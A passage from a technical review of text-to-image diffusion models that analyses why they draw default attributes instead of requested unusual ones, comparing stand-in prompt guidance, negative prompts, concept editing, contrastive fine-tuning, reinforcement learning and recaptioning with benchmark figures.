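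Rearranging the formula suggests a better reason why the method works. Write $g = \epsilon_R - \epsilon_\varnothing$ for the effect of the rare prompt and $d = \epsilon_F - \epsilon_R$ for the difference between the two prompts. Ordinary guidance equals $\epsilon_R + (\omega-1)\,g$. AAPB gives

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_R + (\omega-1)\left[g - \frac{g\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2}\,d\right]$$

The extra guidance is the usual guidance without its component along the direction in which the two prompts differ, so it mainly amplifies what the prompts share, which is the attribute.

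Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prediction has only two parts, one for blueness and one for everything that makes a tomato, including its red. "A blue tomato" changes these parts by 1 and 4, and "a blue object" changes them by 1 and 0. At $\omega = 7$, ordinary guidance multiplies both changes from "a blue tomato" by 7, giving 7 and 28. AAPB gives 7 and 4, so the blue is as strong as under ordinary guidance, but the tomato and its red are no longer exaggerated.

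Real predictions don't divide so neatly, and Lee and colleagues didn't test this explanation. But they found that $\gamma$ averaged about 0.5 on RareBench and stayed fairly steady, so the stand-in was useful throughout generation.

### How much the stand-ins improve the images

The table compares the methods on RareBench with the same image model, Stable Diffusion 3, and the same judge, GPT-4o. The last row shows the results when GPT-4o only reworded the prompt to make it easier to draw.

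| Method | Property | Shape | Texture | Action | Complex | Several objects, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 49.4 | 76.3 | 53.1 | 71.9 | 65.0 | 58.7 |
| R2F | 89.4 | 79.4 | 81.9 | 80.0 | 72.5 | 67.5 |
| ADAPT | 96.3 | 88.8 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 79.4 | 78.1 |
| AAPB | 96.9 | 89.4 | 87.5 | 85.6 | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| Reworded prompt | 64.4 | 65.6 | 55.6 | 85.6 | 65.6 | – |

R2F helped most with textures and with properties, which are mainly features added to the subject. It made little difference to shapes. Rewording the prompt did better than R2F on actions but lowered the score for shapes. Some prompts, such as a diamond-shaped durian, failed even after careful rewording but worked with R2F.

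All these images used a single seed, so each category score rests on 40 images. Ruan and colleagues found with FLUX.1 that scores can shift by several points from one seed to another. A change of seed could therefore account for the difference between ADAPT and AAPB, but not for R2F's gain of 40 points on properties. The scores for the original prompt and for R2F are identical in all three papers, so the two later ones probably copied them instead of scoring the images again.

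People also preferred the images made with stand-ins, but two groups of raters disagreed about how much better those images were. Averaged over all eight categories, R2F scored 14 points higher than the original prompt when GPT-4o rated the images. The lead was 7 points among the ten people in the study by Park and colleagues, and 13 points among the eleven people in the AAPB study. For texture, it was 9 points in the first group and 25 in the second.

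In the AAPB paper's evaluation, AAPB averaged 66.3, compared with 62.1 for R2F. Most of the difference came from prompts that list several objects, where AAPB led by 17 points, compared with only about 2 on single objects. In a separate study, 20 people compared ADAPT with R2F on 40 pairs of images, and ADAPT received 22.7% more votes. The later methods may therefore improve only modestly on R2F for a prompt like "a blue tomato".

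Huberman and colleagues tested SAP on different prompts, which mostly describe odd scenes, so its results need a separate comparison. GPT-4o scored the images on a scale from 20 to 100, over three seeds. On 100 difficult prompts from a collection called Whoops!, SAP raised FLUX.1's score from 44.3 to 62.1 and Stable Diffusion 3's from 55.7 to 64.4. R2F reached 57.1 with Stable Diffusion 3 on the same prompts. On the full collection of 500 prompts, which is easier overall, SAP raised FLUX.1's score from 78.9 to 85.1.

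In one study, 61 people voted on which image better matched the prompt. SAP's image won 81% of the time against plain FLUX.1 and 75% against R2F. The comparison with FLUX.1 is more informative because SAP used the same image model.

### Scores that change from paper to paper

Baseline scores for these methods vary enough to affect the conclusions. Park and colleagues give the unmodified fast version of FLUX.1 a score of 58.1 for properties in their main comparison and 72.5 in a later test with four denoising steps. R2F raised the score to 78.7 in the later test, a gain of 6 points, but the two baseline scores differ by 14.

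A fast model that takes only four steps also has little opportunity to alternate between the two prompts, so R2F instead blends their embeddings during the first step or two. This raised scores in four of the five single-object categories but lowered the complex one from 73.7 to 68.7.

R2F's shape score with SDXL is 71.9 in the original study and 77.5 in the AAPB study. Human scores differ even more. Raters gave Stable Diffusion 3 a score of 66.9 for properties in Park and colleagues' study and 46.3 in the AAPB study.

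The most extreme case is a version of R2F that Huberman and colleagues adapted to the 50-step FLUX.1. It scored 25.3 on their 40 contradictory prompts, where the lowest possible score is 20, while plain FLUX.1 scored 57.2. A score that close to the minimum suggests a problem with the adaptation. The official version of R2F for the fast FLUX.1 scored 59.3.

### Does it matter who picks the stand-in?

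A stand-in needs the right attribute, but the noun seems to matter little. Lee and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the noun for single objects on RareBench. One method always replaced it with "object", so "a hairy frog" became "a hairy object". The table gives averages over five categories. Without a stand-in, the average was 63.1.

| How the stand-in was chosen | R2F | AAPB |
|---|---|---|
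| By GPT-4o | 80.6 | 87.9 |
| By Llama 3, a small open language model | 76.4 | 81.0 |
| By replacing the noun with "object" | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| At random | 68.0 | 71.0 |

With R2F, "object" worked slightly better than the stand-ins GPT-4o chose. This fits the rearranged formula for AAPB, in which the stand-in mainly supplies the attribute without the problematic noun. A random phrase, which usually lacks the attribute, helped much less.

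Counting words in captions was a poor way to choose stand-ins. Park and colleagues searched LAION for the word that most often follows each attribute, so the stand-in for "a bearded apple" became "a bearded man". Using these stand-ins lowered R2F's score for properties from 89.4 to 81.3. A man has a body and face that the apple doesn't need, though the team attributes the drop to the poor quality of the captions.

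SAP depends much more on the language model, which has to plan the layout and timing as well as the wording. Removing the 20 worked examples from the model's instructions lowered SAP's score on the difficult prompts from 62.1 to 48.0, not far above plain FLUX.1. Asking for the plan without an explanation lowered the score to 46.5. The exact timing of the switches mattered less. Moving them by one step made almost no difference to the score, and moving them by up to two lowered it by about 4 points.

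These methods need little extra computation compared with many other remedies. R2F took 20.6 seconds per image, not counting the language model, compared with 20.0 for Stable Diffusion 3. AAPB took about 40% longer than Stable Diffusion 3 because it needs three predictions at each step instead of two. SAP needs no extra predictions because it uses one prompt per step.

### Pushing away from the default

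Besides strengthening the unusual attribute, a program can directly weaken the usual one. This makes sense if the problem is "prior dominance", as Ni and colleagues argue in *RADIANCE*.

The simplest way is a negative prompt. The program replaces the empty prompt in classifier-free guidance with a description of the unwanted result, so that guidance extrapolates from "a red tomato" to "a blue tomato":

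$$\epsilon_{\text{red}} + \omega(\epsilon_{\text{blue}} - \epsilon_{\text{red}})$$

The earlier invented example started from one blue tomato for every 19 red ones, and ideal guidance at $\omega = 2$ made 36% of them blue. Suppose the negative prompt produces only one blue tomato for every 1,999 red ones. Ideal guidance would then give odds of

$$\frac{1}{1999}\left(\frac{1999}{19}\right)^{2} \approx 5.5$$

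or 85% blue. But real guidance differs from the ideal, and moving away from red could also lead to a green tomato if the model pays little attention to "blue".

The available test is discouraging. Huberman and colleagues had a VLM choose negative prompts for Stable Diffusion 3, which raised the score on the difficult Whoops! prompts only from 55.7 to 56.3, and on their own contradictory prompts from 57.5 to 58.8. These prompts mostly describe scenes, where it can be hard to name the one thing to avoid, whereas it is obvious for a tomato.

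Kang and Zwicker use a more selective correction, which they call Default Completion Repulsion. It relies on their second, more common prompt, such as "a clay pot under natural lighting" for "a glowing clay pot". Let $\epsilon_c$ be the prediction for the real prompt and $\epsilon_d$ the prediction for this default prompt. The program computes

$$\Delta = \omega(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing), \qquad a = \omega_d(\epsilon_d - \epsilon_\varnothing) - \Delta$$

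Here $\Delta$ is the ordinary guidance and $a$ is the direction from there towards the default. The scale $\omega_d$ is smaller than $\omega$. The program then removes some of the guidance that points in the direction of $a$:

$$\Delta^{*} = \Delta - \alpha_t\,\eta\,\frac{\max(a\cdot\Delta,\,0)}{\lVert a\rVert^2}\,a$$

The constant $\eta$ sets the overall strength, and $\alpha_t$ changes it from step to step. When their product is 1, the correction removes everything along $a$. A projection removes only the part that leads towards the default, whereas subtracting the whole default prediction could also remove things that both prompts need, such as the pot.

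The formula acts less often than this description suggests. The term $a\cdot\Delta$ is positive only when

$$\omega_d(\epsilon_d - \epsilon_\varnothing)\cdot\Delta > \lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

Because $\omega_d$ is smaller than $\omega$, the correction applies only when the default prompt changes the prediction considerably more than the real prompt does. With $\omega = 6$ and $\omega_d = 3$, for example, the default prompt's effect must be more than twice as large. If "a red tomato" and "a blue tomato" affect the prediction about equally, the correction is zero and the program uses ordinary guidance.

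The timing may also be a problem for colour. Kang and Zwicker don't apply the correction in the earliest steps, because doing so disrupted the scene, and they increase $\alpha_t$ afterwards. But an object's colour seems to settle early, so the correction might be strongest only after the tomato is already red.

They report better results than with ordinary guidance or negative prompts in all eight of their prompt categories. However, they tested videos, mainly from the Mochi model. Their examples include a rainbow at night and a snowy beach, which could behave quite differently from the colour of a single object in a still image.

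CI-Diff, which Jiang and colleagues developed to counter common knowledge bias, is closer to the problem because it works on still images. It has a separate guidance scale for the rare concept, set to 5 by default, and also intervenes in the image during most of the generation. The team tested it on RareBench and on additional prompts for styles and scenes.

Its results aren't directly comparable with R2F's, because Jiang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 3.5 with 30 steps. Their CLIP score can miss an unusual colour, and their HPSv2 score comes from a version of the reward model that most strongly favoured a default in the study by Abdel Magid and colleagues. Their scores from a language model and from human raters are more useful for judging whether the unusual attribute appeared.

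### The evidence on colour

R2F hardly changed the colour results on T2I-CompBench. Stable Diffusion 3's score rose from 90.3 to 90.5 when judged by GPT-4o, and from 84.0 to 84.3 when judged by BLIP. This suggests that R2F does not harm results on ordinary prompts, but it provides little evidence about overrides, because GPT-4 judged that only 17% of the benchmark's prompts contain anything rare, compared with 98% in RareBench.

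The set of prompts with uncommon modifiers by Rassin and colleagues is a more useful test. Colours make up 13 of its 26 attributes, and GPT-4 judged 62% of the prompts rare. On prompts with one object, R2F raised the score from 74.0 to 79.5 when GPT-4o rated the images, and from 79.0 to 82.0 when people did. These gains are much smaller than those for hairy frogs. The scores also cover colours and other attributes together, and many of the objects have no strong default colour.

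Language models tend to choose stand-ins that preserve the object's usual appearance so that the switch is smoother, which could cause trouble with colour. In R2F's examples, "a banana-shaped apple" starts as a banana-shaped red object, and glass sunflowers start as yellow items made of glass. ADAPT's instructions turn a glass peach into a pink glass sphere. In SAP, Huberman and colleagues similarly start a pizza with grapes as one with traditional toppings, to settle its shape and colour first.

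That works when the unusual attribute is a shape or a material. It would fail for a blue tomato, because starting with an ordinary tomato would settle the colour as red. The stand-in should instead be something with the requested colour and a similar shape, such as a blue ball. Using the ball briefly might be enough if the colour settles in the first few steps and the model has only a weak tendency to restore the red. None of these studies measured this for objects with a strong default colour.

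The closest example is Huberman and colleagues' prompt "Shrek is blue". Shrek is a green cartoon ogre, so green competes with the requested blue as red does for a tomato. SAP drew a blue Shrek, while the other methods compared, including R2F, had trouble with the prompt. This is a single published example, but it shows that guidance alone can sometimes overcome a strong default colour.

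## Does editing or retraining the model remove the default?

Editing a model can replace an object's default attribute in less than a second, but it doesn't make the model follow whatever colour word the prompt contains. Retraining helps models draw ordinary colours and match attributes to the right objects, but there is little evidence that it stops the default from overriding an unusual attribute in the prompt. In the most detailed study, a model that never drew a brown orange before retraining still didn't draw one afterwards.

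### Turning roses blue

TIME, an editing method developed by Orgad and colleagues, takes a source prompt that doesn't specify the attribute, such as "a pack of roses", and a destination prompt that does, such as "a pack of blue roses". After the edit, a prompt for roses should produce blue ones.

TIME changes the matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, which turn each word's embedding into a key and a value for cross-attention. For each word in the source prompt, with embedding $c_i$, the program finds the embedding $c_i^*$ of the same word in the destination prompt. It discards the embedding of "blue" itself, but the text encoder has already mixed some of the blue into the other words. The target for each word is then $v_i^* = W_V c_i^*$, and the program looks for a new matrix $W'_V$ that minimises

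$$\sum_i \lVert W'_V c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W'_V - W_V \rVert^2$$

The first term moves the source words to their targets, and the second keeps the new matrix close to the old one. The keys have the same loss. No training is necessary, because the minimum has an exact formula:

$$W'_V = \Big(\lambda W_V + \sum_i v_i^* c_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i c_i c_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

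With a single word, this formula simplifies enough to show how the edit spreads. For any embedding $u$, the new value is

$$W'_V u = W_V u + \frac{c \cdot u}{\lambda + \lVert c \rVert^2}\,(v^* - W_V c)$$

The edit shifts every embedding in the direction from ordinary roses to blue ones, in proportion to the embedding's overlap with $c$. If $c$ has length 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, "roses" moves 91% of the way to its target, and an embedding whose overlap with $c$ is 0.5 moves half as far. This helps the edit work on prompts such as "a vase of roses", but it can also turn other flowers blue.

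In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the edit changes 2.2% of the image generator's weights and takes about 0.4 seconds. Orgad and colleagues tested 104 such edits, each with five related prompts whose images should change and five neighbouring prompts whose images should not. After an edit from "a dog" to "a green dog", for example, a puppy should be green but a cat should not.

The new attribute appeared in 88% of images for the edited prompts and 69% for the related ones. For the neighbouring prompts, the share of images that kept their usual appearance fell from 90% to 68%. Raising $\lambda$ reduces the effect on neighbouring prompts, but the edit then works for fewer related prompts.

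### Why a new default doesn't fix an override

After the TIME edit, the model draws roses blue by default when the prompt doesn't specify a colour. Drawing red, blue or green roses on request is a different ability, which requires the model to follow colour words reliably.

The edit doesn't seem to stop the model from following requests that contradict the new default. When Orgad and colleagues edited professions to be male by default, prompts for a woman in those professions produced one 99.7% of the time, compared with 100% before. When they made the default female, the success rate for prompts requesting a man fell from 94% to 88.4%. But these requests nearly always worked before the edit, so the test can't show whether editing helps when a request usually fails.

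TIME is unlikely to help in that case, because it takes its target from the model's response to the destination prompt. If "a blue tomato" produces a red tomato, the edit copies the keys and values that produced the red one. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that TIME cannot teach a model anything new. Its success on an edit correlated with how well the unedited model handled the destination prompt (0.73), even though they had already excluded prompts that the model rendered poorly.

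A later editing study, *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment* (2024), removed more edits from the same dataset as unnatural and too hard for the model. Nine of the ten on its list are for unusual colours, including a blue banana, a green dog and a purple frog. Excluding them makes sense when comparing editing methods, but they would be the most informative prompts about overrides.

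### Protecting other concepts

TIME's second term protects all embeddings equally. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replace it with a list $P$ of concepts to preserve, alongside the list $E$ of concepts to edit:

$$\sum_{i \in E} \lVert W' c_i - v_i^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \lVert W' c_j - W c_j \rVert^2$$

This method also has an exact solution and can make many edits at once. Someone turning roses blue could list poppies and tulips as flowers to leave unchanged.

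Gandikota and colleagues used the method to erase artists' styles, remove offensive content and reduce social bias. It could erase 100 artists' styles with little damage to image quality, but erasing 500 made the images much worse, and they matched their prompts poorly.

Their procedure for social bias comes closest to removing a default. It adds a little of several attributes to a concept, then adjusts the amounts until the model draws each attribute as often as desired. The same approach might make a model draw red, blue and green tomatoes equally often, so a prompt for a blue one would have a weaker default to overcome. They did not test this on colours, and it would work only if the model could already draw tomatoes in those colours.

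### Editing the text encoder instead

*ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) edits one layer of CLIP's text encoder and leaves the image generator unchanged. The method searches for a vector to insert into this layer at the word "roses" so that the end token's vector for "a pack of roses" moves close to the one for "a pack of blue roses". The loss also pushes the end token's vector away from the vectors for the original prompt and for unrelated prompts, such as "a cat". A small change to the layer's weights then makes the encoder produce the inserted vector by itself.

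The table gives results on the TIME dataset, as percentages. The last row shows the unedited model's results when the prompt names the new attribute wherever it should appear.

| Method | Edited prompt shows the new attribute | Related prompts show it | Neighbouring prompts stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 4 | 6 | 96 |
| TIME | 83 | 64 | 76 |
| ReFACT | 98 | 88 | 79 |
| No edit, attribute named in the prompt | 97 | 93 | 96 |

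The figures for TIME differ from those in its own paper partly because Arad and colleagues used another version of CLIP to classify the images. ReFACT spread the new attribute much better than TIME, perhaps because it works through the end token, which seems to carry much of the information about an unusual colour in Stable Diffusion 1.4. ReFACT still changed about a fifth of the images that should have stayed the same. It also sometimes altered more than intended. For example, an edit to a single facial feature could give the person a different face.

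Researchers disagree about how many edits ReFACT can handle. Arad and colleagues made 90 in sequence and found that they worked almost as well as single edits. *Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), which proposes a competing method, reports that ReFACT performed poorly beyond 30.

These methods may not carry over to newer models. TIME discards the vector for "blue" and relies on the trace that "blue" leaves in the vectors for the other words. In FLUX.1, the main text encoder leaves almost no trace of "green" in the vector for "dog", so TIME's edit would have little to copy.

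### Training on pairs of contrasting pictures

Training can in principle add an ability the model lacks. In *Progressive Compositionality in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Han, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on about 15,000 pairs of pictures that differ mainly in one detail. For example, a prompt for a blue backpack comes with a picture of a blue backpack and a similar picture of a red backpack.

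GPT-4 wrote the prompts, and Stable Diffusion 3 drew 10 to 20 candidates for each. A vision-language model then answered questions about the candidates, such as what colour the bowl was. The candidate that best matched the prompt became the correct picture. For colours and textures, an editing program then altered it to make the incorrect one.

Besides the usual training loss, the model learned from a contrastive loss. Let $s^+$ be the similarity between the prompt's CLIP vector and the network's internal representation of the correct picture, and $s^-$ the same for the wrong one. The loss is

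$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(s^+/\tau)}{\exp(s^+/\tau) + \exp(s^-/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to the difference. When the two similarities are equal, the loss is $\log 2$, and it approaches zero as the correct picture pulls ahead. This supplies a comparison that CLIP's own training rarely required.

Training moved from single objects to pairs of objects and then to complicated scenes. The table shows how much each part of the method added to T2I-CompBench scores, which are out of 100.

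| Version | Colour | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 50.7 | 42.2 | 49.2 |
| Fine-tuned on the new pictures | 63.6 | 47.6 | 61.6 |
| With the contrastive loss | 69.5 | 54.4 | 67.7 |
| With training in three stages | 71.0 | 54.6 | 72.3 |

Each row adds one component to the same model, so the comparison is controlled. The pictures alone produced well over half of the colour gain. Stable Diffusion 3, a stronger model, generated them, so Stable Diffusion 2 was partly learning to imitate it.

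Han and colleagues aimed for natural, reasonable scenes, and their examples are mostly of ordinary colours. The pairs would be well suited to teaching a model to override defaults if the wrong picture showed the default, such as a red tomato beside a blue one. The method also tends to filter out the hardest unusual combinations, because a VLM rewrote the caption to fit the picture when none of the candidates matched a prompt well. If Stable Diffusion 3 drew only red tomatoes for "a blue tomato", the VLM would change the caption to describe a red tomato, and the request for a blue one would be missing from the training set.

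Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 2 had a good average score but was weak on new pairings. Han and colleagues report only overall scores, which may also hide such a weakness.

### A reward that ignores colour

Another approach is to score the model's own images and train it to produce more like those that score well. *Multigranular Alignment via Linguistic Decomposition and Reward Optimization* (Liu, Jin and Chiang, 2026) does this with GranAligner, a method built on Stable Diffusion 1.5. GranAligner first splits the prompt into noun phrases, such as "a red teddy bear" and "a christmas hat", and encodes each one separately to help the model keep attributes with their objects.

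The program then ranks the resulting images using two rewards. The first compares the prompt with an automatic caption of the image. For the second, an image tagger lists the objects it finds, and a language model gives each one 2 points if it certainly belongs in the scene, 0.5 if it might, and 0 if it is unlikely. The program then fine-tunes a small set of added weights on the highest-ranked images.

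The second reward can't detect an override. In the paper's example, "a white sheep and a red car", it gives a full score for the tags "sheep" and "car", whatever colour the objects are. The first reward could detect a wrong colour, but only if the caption mentions it.

GranAligner's measured gains are small. Its CLIP score on ordinary captions was 0.339, compared with 0.334 for the best competing method and 0.318 for Stable Diffusion. On the two-object prompts of CC-500, which were scored without checking the objects' colours, both objects appeared in 35.4% of its images, compared with 34.9% for the best competitor and 31.0% for Stable Diffusion.

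Most of the improvement came from splitting the prompt, which alone raised the CLIP score to 0.335. Training alone raised it to 0.321. As printed, the formula for the loss based on the second reward gives zero for every image, so this loss would have no effect on training. If the formula is correct, any benefit from the second reward must come from choosing better training images.

### What reinforcement learning does to unusual colours

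*Flow-GRPO* (2025) introduced a more powerful form of reward training. For each prompt, the model generates a group of images, and a program gives each image a reward $r_i$. The image's advantage is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $s$ its standard deviation. Training makes images with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A further term, the KL penalty, discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour.

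If every image in the group shows a red tomato, the model has no example of the requested colour to learn from. In a group of 24, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{24}$, where $p$ is the chance that a single image shows the requested colour. It is about 1% when $p$ is one in six, 29% when $p$ is 5%, and 79% when $p$ is 1%. The method should therefore work much better on requests that sometimes succeed than on those that almost never do.

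Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, tested this on the medium-sized Stable Diffusion 3.5. They generated 32 images for each of GenEval's 553 prompts, using the same seeds before and after Flow-GRPO training. None of the prompts had appeared in training. The table gives the success rate for a single image and the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 images, as percentages.

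| Request | One image, before | One image, after | Any of 32, before | Any of 32, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coloured object | 71 | 89 | 96 | 97 |
| Two coloured objects | 37 | 79 | 90 | 98 |
| Two objects in a given position | 16 | 94 | 69 | 100 |

After training, the model could draw arrangements that it had never produced before. For single coloured objects, training mostly made the model succeed more often at what it could already do, and a user could have matched the trained model by generating five images with the original and keeping the best. The effect on attribute binding was between these two.

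Four of the 94 single-colour prompts had no success in 32 images before training, and three of them still had none afterwards. One was "a brown orange", which the model kept drawing in orange. Another was "a purple bear", where the model got the colour right but drew a toy, which the automatic judge counted as a teddy bear instead of a bear.

Across all the skills except position, a prompt's final success rate depended strongly on its initial rate. Prompts that initially had no successes in 32 images reached 31% on average, those with one or two reached 44%, and those with three to eight reached 82%. FLUX.1 succeeded about one time in six on the blue pomegranate and two similar prompts, which would put them in the last group. Training might therefore fix many overrides of that kind, though the groups mix several skills and come from a different model.

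Zhang and Liu suggest that training can repair a failure when many prompts share its cause. Training on cups and umbrellas can help with other arrangements because the model makes the same kind of mistake in all of them. Training on other prompts does not help in this way when the fault is in how the model interprets one word, and the KL penalty discourages changes to that interpretation. This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure the shared cause directly.

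A version trained without the KL penalty passed the brown orange test 97% of the time by drawing a dried orange slice, which is brown but may not be what the user wanted. Its images also had the same pale background and nearly identical compositions. It succeeded on "a white sandwich" only 3% of the time, compared with 28% before any training and 84% when trained with the penalty.

It is unclear whether training on one object's unusual colours would help with another's. *dFlowGRPO* (2026) applied a similar method to a model that works on discrete tokens, training it on 60 kinds of object and testing it on 20 others. Accuracy rose from 72% to 79% for single colours and from 56% to 76% for binding. These results show that the training carries over to new objects, but not whether it helps with a colour that conflicts with the object's default.

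Zhang and Liu found that improvements transfer to new objects more slowly in hard cases. In a smaller experiment on positions, they looked at prompts on which the original model had always failed. After 78,000 training images, the model succeeded on 45% of images when both objects had appeared in the training prompts, but on only 14% when neither had. If colours behave the same way, training on blue bananas would improve images of unusually coloured bananas well before it improved images of unusually coloured tomatoes.

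### Learning from coloured shapes

Learned judges can make mistakes that the image model may learn to exploit. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* by training on pictures that ordinary code can check. A program creates a scene of circles, squares and triangles in eight colours and lists facts about it, such as "the red circles are left of the blue squares". It then writes some of these facts into a prompt.

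The program scores the model's image by finding regions of each colour, identifying their shapes from their outlines and checking every requirement. It gives partial credit. For instance, if the red circles are left of the blue squares but too close to them, the score depends on how much of the required distance separates them.

Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO on 100,000 of the easier tasks. The model's accuracy on their benchmark rose from 2.8% to 28.3%. The training also helped with ordinary objects, raising the GenEval score from 0.616 to 0.729. On 160 natural prompts, human raters preferred the trained model's images 71.6% of the time.

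Li and colleagues also trained a version of the same model with rewards for prompts about real objects, and it reached 0.688 on GenEval. The model trained on shapes beat that version by 0.150 on position and 0.103 on counting, but by only 0.025 on giving the right colours to two objects. The two were about equal on single coloured objects. Training on shapes had some side effects, including a vase that came out as a flat shape without shading.

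None of the benchmarks in the study isolates rare pairs. The training is also unlikely to help much with them, because circles and squares have no usual colour, so a model can learn to make a circle blue without overcoming a default. A similar program that checked the colour of real objects would be more useful, since measuring pixels doesn't involve assuming that tomatoes are red. It would still need a reliable way to find the tomato in the image.

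### Do more detailed captions help?

Recaptioning replaces the captions in the training data with more detailed ones. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) describes a common approach, which is to train a captioning model on a small set of detailed human captions, use it to caption every training image, and train the image generator on the recaptioned images.

Stating usual attributes in training captions could reduce overrides, because leaving "red" out of the labels on red triangles was enough to cause them in the experiments with coloured shapes. If captions always mentioned that a tomato was red, the model might learn to separate the colour from the object, even if the data contained no blue tomatoes.

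Controlled comparisons show that training captions affect how well models follow prompts in general. *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) trained Stable Diffusion 2 with and without added machine-written captions, and adding them made images match their prompts better. *Precision or Recall?* (2024) found that accurate captions and captions that covered more of the picture both helped, but accuracy mattered more. A captioner that called every tomato "red", whatever its actual color, could therefore do harm.

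Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive controlled tests in *i1*. They trained otherwise identical models on the same images with captions from five different VLMs, and the choice of captioner made a substantial difference. They also varied caption length. On GenEval, a model trained only on short captions scored 0.47 with the original short prompts and 0.60 when a language model expanded them. A model trained only on long captions scored 0.17 with the short prompts and 0.73 with the expanded ones.

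Long captions therefore worked best, but only with long prompts. Even repeating the short prompts 12 times raised the score from 0.17 to 0.49. A user who types just "a blue tomato" into a model trained on long captions could get a worse result than before because the prompt is short. These studies measured general prompt-following, so only the results from the small models support the idea that recaptioning weakens default colours.

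### Do larger text encoders help?

The case for larger text encoders goes back to *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), which introduced Google's Imagen model. It found that enlarging the text encoder improved the match between image and prompt more than enlarging the image network did. T5-XXL, the largest encoder compared, gave the best results. FLUX.1 also uses T5-XXL but still draws red pomegranates when asked for blue ones, so a large encoder is not enough to prevent overrides.

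Later controlled tests found less consistent benefits. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) compared two sizes of each of two language models. The larger version of each model was better overall, but the two models improved at different skills. With Qwen2, for example, counting and negation hardly changed.

Zeng and colleagues found that a larger encoder was not necessarily better, even within the same family. They also reproduced much of the improvement that some models get from several encoders by feeding one encoder's output through two separate adapters, the small networks that prepare text vectors for the image generator. Enlarging a single adapter worked even better.

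That fits the evidence that newer encoders preserve an unusual attribute but the generator doesn't make full use of it. A better adapter might help the generator combine "blue" with "tomato", though Zeng and colleagues did not test rare pairs.

Comparing finished models can't show whether editing or retraining removes the default. The closed models that Lei and colleagues tested did much better than the open ones on counterfactual prompts, but the two groups may differ in size, training images, captions, text encoder, reward training and prompt rewriting all at once. The closed models' lead shows that better results are possible, but not which of these differences produced them.
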